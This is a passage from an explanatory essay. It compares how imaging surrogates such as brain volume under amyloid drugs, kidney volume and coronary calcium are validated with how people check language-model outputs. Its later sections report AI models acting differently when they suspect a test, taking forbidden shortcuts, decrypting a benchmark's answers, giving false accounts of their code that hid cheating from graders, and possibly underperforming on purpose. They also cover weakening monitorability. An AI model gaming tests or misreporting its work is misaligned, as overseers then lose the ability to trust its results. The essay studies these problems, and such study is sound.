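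*Amyloid-accumulating cortical regions show selectively greater longitudinal thinning* (Das, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a different pattern in 45 patients on lecanemab, with the cortex thinning more in patients with ARIA in regions that tend to collect amyloid. The scans covered only about six months on average, so this is weaker evidence than the gantenerumab trials. The two drugs may also differ.

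In *"Paradoxical" Cerebral Volume Changes in Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapy Trials* (2025), Fox, Charil and colleagues, several of whom work for lecanemab's maker, Eisai, report that greater volume loss on the drug was not associated with worse symptoms or more signs of nerve damage. In the gantenerumab trials, by contrast, people whose cortex shrank more also declined more, to a similar degree on the drug and on placebo.

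Neither result settles the matter, because most of each person's shrinkage comes from the disease. If a patient on lecanemab loses 22 millilitres, nobody can tell how much the drug caused, since nobody knows how much that patient would have lost on placebo. Tonietto and colleagues therefore prefer to compare whole trials. Across trials, drugs that caused more shrinkage also tended to give better clinical results. This pattern is reassuring but not conclusive, because the drugs that clear the most amyloid could help patients overall while also killing some nerve cells.

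Alves and Ayton (2026) make a similar argument in *Missing tissue, missing data* and say that such harm might explain why a benefit would fade. They cite a post-mortem study that found fewer nerve cells in people who had received AN1792, an early amyloid vaccine, than in untreated patients. Belder and colleagues suggest that the treatment may have removed cells that were already sick.

Because the hippocampus is spared and decline is slower, lecanemab and donanemab are unlikely to be simply speeding up Alzheimer's disease. The white matter result makes it almost as unlikely that cleared plaque is the whole explanation. Some loss of nerve cells remains possible.

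### What would settle the question

If the extra loss of brain volume comes from clearing plaques, it should stop once they are gone. If the drug also protects nerve cells, the brain should then shrink more slowly than it would without treatment. Continued rapid shrinkage would point to degeneration.

There are early signs of the first pattern. According to Alzforum, people who had cleared most of their plaque after 12 months on lecanemab went on to lose brain volume at about the same rate as the placebo group. But people who clear plaque quickly may be healthier to begin with. In the main donanemab trial, those who finished treatment within a year started with less amyloid and better cognitive scores than the group as a whole.

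That trial could provide a better test, because patients stopped taking donanemab once their plaque was low. *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease* (Zimmer, Sims and colleagues, 2025) reports results after three years. People who had started on donanemab had declined by 1.2 points less than similar untreated people from a separate study, although most had stopped taking the drug. This is evidence against serious delayed harm, but the outside comparison group and the many dropouts limit it. The researchers, all from the drug's manufacturer, did not report brain volumes. They could test both explanations by comparing brain shrinkage after treatment ended with shrinkage in similar untreated people, using the same software.

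Even if the shrinkage stopped, the drug could have killed some cells while clearing the plaques. To rule that out, researchers would need to count nerve cells in treated and untreated patients after death.

Alves and colleagues also want doctors to monitor each patient's brain volume when deciding whether to continue treatment. Current measurements are poorly suited to this because the extra volume loss on lecanemab, about 0.4% over 18 months, is close to the smallest change the best programs can detect in one person. It is also hard to separate from the loss the disease causes, which varies between patients.

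### Kidney volume in polycystic kidney disease

Total kidney volume has gained more acceptance as a surrogate. In autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition, fluid-filled cysts enlarge the kidneys over decades. Kidney function often stays normal until much of the organ is damaged, so a trial in early disease could take many years if its endpoint were a decline in function. Kidney volume changes much sooner, growing by about 5% a year on average, and people with larger kidneys for their age tend to lose function earlier.

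In 2016, the FDA accepted total kidney volume as a way to choose trial participants whose disease is likely to progress quickly. The agency also lists it as a surrogate endpoint for accelerated approval, which allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company usually has to confirm the benefit in a further trial.

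Tolvaptan is one of two drugs that show why the FDA has not gone further. In a three-year trial of 1,445 patients, kidneys grew by 2.8% a year on tolvaptan and 5.5% on placebo, and kidney function also worsened more slowly on the drug. The FDA still declined to approve tolvaptan for this use in 2013, then approved it in 2018 after a second trial confirmed the effect on function.

Everolimus also slowed kidney growth. In the first year of a trial with 433 patients, kidneys grew by 102 millilitres on the drug and 157 on placebo. But after two years, the standard estimate of kidney function had fallen by 8.9 units on everolimus and 7.7 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If regulators had relied on volume alone, everolimus would have looked effective.

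Kidney volume is still a better surrogate than brain volume is for amyloid drugs, because growing cysts directly damage the kidney. A drug that slows their growth has a good chance of protecting the kidney, unless it harms the kidney in another way.

### Telling patients about calcium on old scans

Doctors can also use a measurement to decide whom to treat. This use should be judged by whether patients do better when their doctors know the result. The best way to test this is to report the result for some patients, chosen at random, and not for others.

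The NOTIFY-1 trial used coronary calcium, a sign of disease in the heart's arteries, to guide treatment. Researchers at Stanford ran software on old chest CT scans to find people who had calcium but no known artery disease and no prescription for statins, which lower cholesterol. A radiologist confirmed the calcium in 173 of 194 people. The researchers then randomly chose about half of the 173 and told them and their doctors about the finding.

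| Within six months | Told about the calcium | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Received a statin prescription | 44 of 86 (51%) | 6 of 87 (7%) |
| Had further tests for heart disease | 13 of 86 (15%) | 2 of 87 (2%) |

NOTIFY-1 had a large effect on prescribing, using information already in the hospital's files. But a prescription is itself a surrogate for preventing heart attacks, and the trial was far too small and short to measure an effect on them.

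By a rough calculation, a trial of notification would need about 7,000 people in each group and ten years of follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in heart attacks and strokes. This assumes that these patients have a 15% risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, that a statin reduces it by a quarter, and that notification puts an extra 44% of people on statins. The average risk would then fall from 15% to about 13.3%. The trial would need even more people if some stopped taking their statins or if the usual-care group later started them.

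Larger trials have tested planned screening, in which people have a scan to look for disease. The Danish DANCAVAS trial invited about 17,000 men aged 65 to 74 to have a CT scan for coronary calcium and several other heart and blood vessel tests. After a median of 5.6 years, 12.6% of the invited men had died, compared with 13.1% of about 30,000 men who received no invitation. The hazard ratio was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.00), so the result is compatible with a small benefit or none. Because the screening combined several tests, the trial cannot show how much the calcium measurement contributed.

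For osteoporosis, the British SCOOP trial used a questionnaire to find women aged 70 to 85 with a high risk of fractures, and then measured their bone density. Over five years, 2.6% of the screened group broke a hip, compared with 3.5% of the control group, although the total number of fractures did not fall significantly. The trial shows that finding and treating people at high risk can prevent hip fractures, but not that software would find the right people on old CT scans or that they would accept treatment. A randomised trial in Taiwan tested software that checks ordinary chest X-rays for signs of osteoporosis. Offering bone density tests to the people it flagged led to more diagnoses, but the trial did not establish that they had fewer fractures.

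So neither NOTIFY-1 nor the Taiwanese trial has shown that opportunistic screening prevents heart attacks, fractures or deaths. The case for it combines two separate findings, that notification leads to more treatment and that treatment helps people at high risk. This argument is reasonable for coronary calcium, because many large trials have tested statins. It is much weaker for measurements such as muscle density, because doctors have no comparably proven drug to offer a patient with a low value.

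### False alarms and follow-up tests

The number of false alarms depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a program detects 90% of people with osteoporosis and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. Among 1,000 older patients, 300 of whom have the disease, it would flag 270 correctly and 70 wrongly. Among 1,000 younger patients, 50 of whom have it, it would flag 45 correctly and 95 wrongly. A bone density scan, which is cheap and uses very little radiation, can easily resolve most false alarms for osteoporosis.

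Heart disease is more difficult because one test can lead to another. A patient whose scan shows calcium may have a stress test, then a catheter examination of the arteries, and then a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. The catheter examination occasionally causes bleeding or a stroke, and the benefit of these procedures is doubtful for many patients. In the ISCHEMIA trial of 5,179 people with stable heart disease, one group began with drugs alone and the other began with a catheter examination and, where suitable, a stent or surgery. Over about three years, the second group did not have clearly fewer heart attacks or deaths.

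In NOTIFY-1, the software flagged 21 people in whom the radiologist did not confirm calcium. A hospital that skipped the radiologist's check to save time would have worried them unnecessarily and might have put some on a statin.

True findings also have downsides. If the NOTIFY-1 results held, notifying 1,000 people would lead to about 440 extra statin prescriptions and 130 extra people having heart tests within six months. Under the earlier assumptions about risk and statins, this would prevent about 17 heart attacks or strokes over ten years. If the patients' ten-year risk were only 5%, it would prevent about six, with the same number of extra tests.

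## What carries over to other AI outputs that people cannot check

People also struggle to check some results from language models. These models learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out research, and they now solve some problems that no expert had solved. Researchers check them much as they check imaging results. They compare a model's answers with an expert's, ask the same question again, compare several models, set problems with known answers, and wait to see whether predictions come true. In mathematics, they can also use a computer to verify a proof, which has no equivalent in imaging.

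### When the expert's answer is wrong

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49, but the researchers had at first marked several of those answers wrong. They consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Once the physicists corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

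Published physics tests contain many such mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review 308 apparent errors by language models on six widely used tests.

| Test | Apparent model errors | Faulty question or answer key | Right answer marked wrong | Real model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
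| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 30 | not known | 2 |
| CritPt | 26 | 21 | not known | 5 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| All six | 308 | 194 | 95 | 19 |

In one case, the grading software gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

Errors in an answer key limit the score of even a perfect model, as a human tracer's errors do in imaging. Of the 202 questions in HLE-Physics, 86 turned out to be faulty. A perfect model that lost the points for all 86 would have scored 57%. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 47%, which had looked poor.

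On four of the tests, the physicists reviewed only questions where every attempt had been marked wrong. They would have missed any wrong answer that matched an error in the answer key, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high. The result for CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of solids and other dense matter, is more convincing because the physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on that test rose from 61% to 87% after the corrections.

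Physicists can settle a disagreement by redoing the calculation, whereas in imaging nobody can find the true volume of a living patient's hippocampus. But redoing the calculation works only while some expert can still follow it. An expert who has seen the model's answer may also adjust their own towards it, as the cardiologists did in the ultrasound trial. Chandra and colleagues report that some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so their solutions could share errors with the models under test.

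### Asking again and looking for contradictions

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so researchers can ask a model the same question many times, much as they scan a patient twice. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three OpenAI models, in sets of 50 answers to the same question. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the sets. In 48% of those sets, the repeated answer was wrong. A smaller version of the model was less consistent but about as accurate.

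Current models are much better at such multiple-choice questions, but checking whether they repeat their answers has the same weakness as in imaging, where a program could pass by returning the same volume for every brain. Ding found that some of the consistency came from an option's position in the list. Shuffling the options can expose this fault, which repeating the identical question would miss.

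Researchers can learn more by asking different questions whose answers have to be consistent with each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any person. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. People cannot tell whether a rating is right, but they know it should stay the same if the two players swap positions.

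Swapping the players changed the rating by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions. The researchers also rotated and reflected 200,000 boards without pawns, which should not matter either. The ratings differed by more than 0.5 for about 180 of these boards (0.09%). In each case, at least one rating must have been wrong by more than 0.25, although the test cannot show which. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so a low rate in ordinary positions does not mean that serious errors are hard to find.

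A model can also be wrong without contradicting itself. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of the statements "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both has certainly made an error, but a model that accepts only the second is also wrong, and its answers are as consistent as the correct ones.

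The same test can reveal errors that two models share. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs of statements. Both accept the false statement in ten pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true one too. Researchers can count these six shared errors without knowing which statements are true. They can't detect the other four, because accepting only the false statement looks like a correct answer. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers.

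Some consistency scores may still help researchers rank forecasting models before the outcomes are known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) reports that some scores correlated strongly with the accuracy of models' forecasts, though others were less informative.

*Position* (2026) goes further and argues that developers should train models to be self-consistent, partly because this often requires no outside source of truth. But such training could weaken the check, because a consistency score is a surrogate for accuracy. A developer might improve the score without improving accuracy, just as the heart drugs suppressed extra beats without preventing deaths. Gorbett and colleagues note that a system trained to answer opposite claims consistently rarely contradicts itself, so this test misses almost all of its remaining errors. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026)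 also found that more consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to known mistakes.

### Language models that share errors

Agreement between imaging programs is weak evidence that they are accurate if they learned from the same outlines. Language models also learn from much of the same internet text, and they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

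Even a modest correlation between two models' errors makes them more likely to accept the same false claim. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in models' written answers. At that level, the 1% would rise to 3.25% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9).

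In their tests of 15 models, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. The tests used matched pairs of claims, one true and one false, so the share would probably be lower where most claims are true. Pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, helped very little. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, the share of false claims accepted by both rose slightly.

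Adding more models also brings little benefit. Gorbett and colleagues cite work by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors all have correlation *r* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Kohli's result therefore implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

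Shared errors are a particular problem when developers use one language model to grade another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. More accurate models deserve better marks and may also resemble the judge more, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

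For example, when a large Qwen model graded answers from other models, it marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Han and colleagues had a similar problem in imaging, where their consensus outlines favoured physicians who drew in the prevailing style. Goel and colleagues tested models that are now old, but they also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

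In forecasting, it is easy to overstate how much AI models share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three developers' models on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. By that definition, two forecasters who both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, because they have the same error on every flip. The high correlations therefore reflect both shared mistakes and chance in the outcomes.

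Statistical methods such as NGSE-Corr offer little help with many of these questions because they need many numerical measurements of the same kind, and a scientific question may have a single yes-or-no answer. Combining methods with different weaknesses, as scientists did with air, alcohol and electrical thermometers, is more useful. For instance, to check a model's calculation of how a fluid flows, researchers could run an established simulation program or measure the flow in a laboratory.

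### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can reach the right answer through a faulty argument, just as a radiomic signature can predict survival without measuring texture. *PHYRD* (2026), a collection of problems in theoretical physics, warns that numerical agreement alone does not show that an argument is valid. This warning applies to the 50 calculations in Chandra and colleagues' test, because the researchers graded only the final answers.

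Language models can at least give reasons for their answers, which most imaging programs cannot. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), six models made clinical decisions and named the medical concepts behind them. On average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but only 9% of the concepts that either model named appeared in both lists, as would happen if each named six concepts and they shared one. Agreement on an answer is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the reasons. The low overlap does not prove that the reasons were wrong, because doctors can also reach the same decision from different evidence.

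In imaging, researchers test whether a signature depends on texture by shuffling the voxels. They can test language models in a similar way, by changing a problem so that the familiar method no longer works. For one problem, Chandra and colleagues adapted a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions, and two of the weaker systems still used the five-dimensional formulas. *PHYRD* includes 43 problems with altered conditions and 63 that ask a model to derive a published result. A model that solves only the published versions may have memorised them.

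### Test problems that a model may recognise

Researchers can make something like a phantom for a language model by starting with the answer. For example, they can multiply two large primes and ask the model for the factors, which are hard to find but easy to check. One of the physics problems worked this way: its author started with an equation, calculated its curve, and asked the AI systems to find an equation from the curve. All five failed, although the intended solution also involved some play on the terms in the question.

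Such problems can test abilities that no expert has, but they may be unlike the problems people want to solve, just as a block of cork is unlike a tumour. A phantom's faults come from its materials and design, but a test of a language model can also be unreliable because the model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

A model that often suspects it is being tested may not be able to tell tests from ordinary work. If it suspected it might be in a test in 90% of its safety evaluations and also in 90% of its ordinary work, it would not be distinguishing between the two.

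The more important question is whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of its Claude models. Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size, or of whether it makes the model look better or worse.

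A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice told it, in the first line of the instructions, that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

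In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, while giving it a false purpose made them worse. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the effect of testing by assuming that every model behaves better in tests.

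A model may also find a test's answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a web research test and decrypted the answers.

One remedy is to take test material from real life. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes replaying earlier conversations with users, with a new model writing the replies. In related work, OpenAI had five models write new replies in about 100,000 public conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with its best estimates of the rates in actual use. This comparison is like checking whether the variation on a phantom matches the variation in patients. Replaying works best for ordinary conversations, since there are no old records of tasks that earlier models could not do.

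### Waiting for events to happen

People can check a forecast against the outcome even if they could not have checked the reasoning behind it. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

Reliably checking a model's probabilities requires many forecasts. Suppose that events a model rates as 70% likely happen only 60% of the time. Researchers would need about 170 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, and more if the events were related, such as several results in the same election. If each forecast looked five years ahead, the model would be obsolete before the test was finished.

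Imaging researchers avoid waiting for outcomes by running new software on old scans, but this is risky with language models. A program that measures muscle is usually built without data on what happened to the patients, whereas a language model's training data may include news about an event it is asked to "predict". *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found signs that its three models had been trained on the outcomes of some questions. Researchers can restrict a test to events after the model's training data ends, but this leaves fewer outcomes to test against. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* adds that a stronger model may get a worse Brier score simply because its training data ends earlier.

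Experiments can test scientific claims in a similar way. If a model predicts that a new material will conduct electricity without resistance, a laboratory can make the material and measure its resistance. But an experiment usually tests one claim at a time, and a successful result may support the prediction while leaving several explanations possible.

### Proofs that a computer can check

None of the imaging methods offers the kind of certainty that a formal proof does. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, which makes every definition and step explicit. A program then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. The check works the same way regardless of who wrote the proof, how long it is, or whether anyone could have found it unaided.

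AI systems have already used this method on famous problems. Chandra and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which came with a formal proof that the equations for a moving fluid can break down after a finite time. They also cite a formal proof about percolation, which concerns networks whose links are open or closed at random. Above a critical share of open links, the network contains an infinite connected cluster. The proof shows that on a grid of two or more dimensions, there is no such cluster exactly at the critical point.

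The formal statement must still match what people meant. Suppose someone wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A careless formal version might state that above any given number there are two primes that differ by at most two, without requiring them to be different. Any prime paired with itself would then count. The computer would correctly accept a short proof of this statement, but it would show only that there are infinitely many primes, which the ancient Greeks already knew.

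This is much like a radiomic score that does not measure what it is named for, but it is easier to detect. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so people can concentrate on reading it and the definitions it uses. They can also try the definitions on simple cases, such as whether 7 and 7 count as a pair, which would expose the mistake.

Formal proof cannot replace the other checks in imaging, because it could establish that a program calculates co-occurrence contrast correctly, but not where a patient's hippocampus ends. Similarly, a proof in physics can show that a conclusion follows from a theory, but not that the theory describes the world.

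Ansari and colleagues tested AI systems on several open problems in physics. Systems of this kind have solved open problems in mathematics, but they did not fully solve any of the physics problems. The lack of an automatic check may be one reason. Chandra and colleagues suggest another, that physicists first have to choose a good question and turn it into a calculation, which current systems do less well.

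### How far the comparison with imaging goes

Imaging programs are easier to validate than language models because they measure the same physical quantity every time. If a program's error in liver volume is about 2% in 200 patients, it will probably be similar in the next patient with a similar scan. A language model answers many kinds of questions, and one that has solved 49 of 50 physics problems could get the next one wrong in any way. Its record gives a rough chance of error on similar problems, but no margin of error for a particular answer.

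A segmentation network may mistake a blood clot for heart muscle but, like other imaging programs, it does not make its errors harder to find when someone is checking. Language models sometimes give false accounts of their own work. When peralice looked through answers that grading software had marked as cheating, the model's explanations at first made the software seem wrong. On closer inspection, the explanations described different numbers from those in the model's code.

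Researchers can look for such behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning or having another model monitor it. Imaging has no close counterpart to these checks. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make these checks possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Fluri and colleagues argue for using checks of this kind on systems that surpass people, because people can still find contradictions in answers they could not have produced. Their chess results support this. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, is more pessimistic about safety tests. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of his talk, such tests now reveal much less about how models behave. In experiments he described, covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers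 suppressed the models' awareness of being tested and fell when they increased it.

Both can be right because they concern different things. If a model finds the factors of a large number, they are correct whether or not it knew it was being tested. But a model that follows a safety rule in a test may still break it in ordinary use. Tests of whether an answer is right are therefore less compromised than tests of behaviour when a model recognises them, provided it has not found the answer key. A failure is harder to interpret in either case, since a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly.
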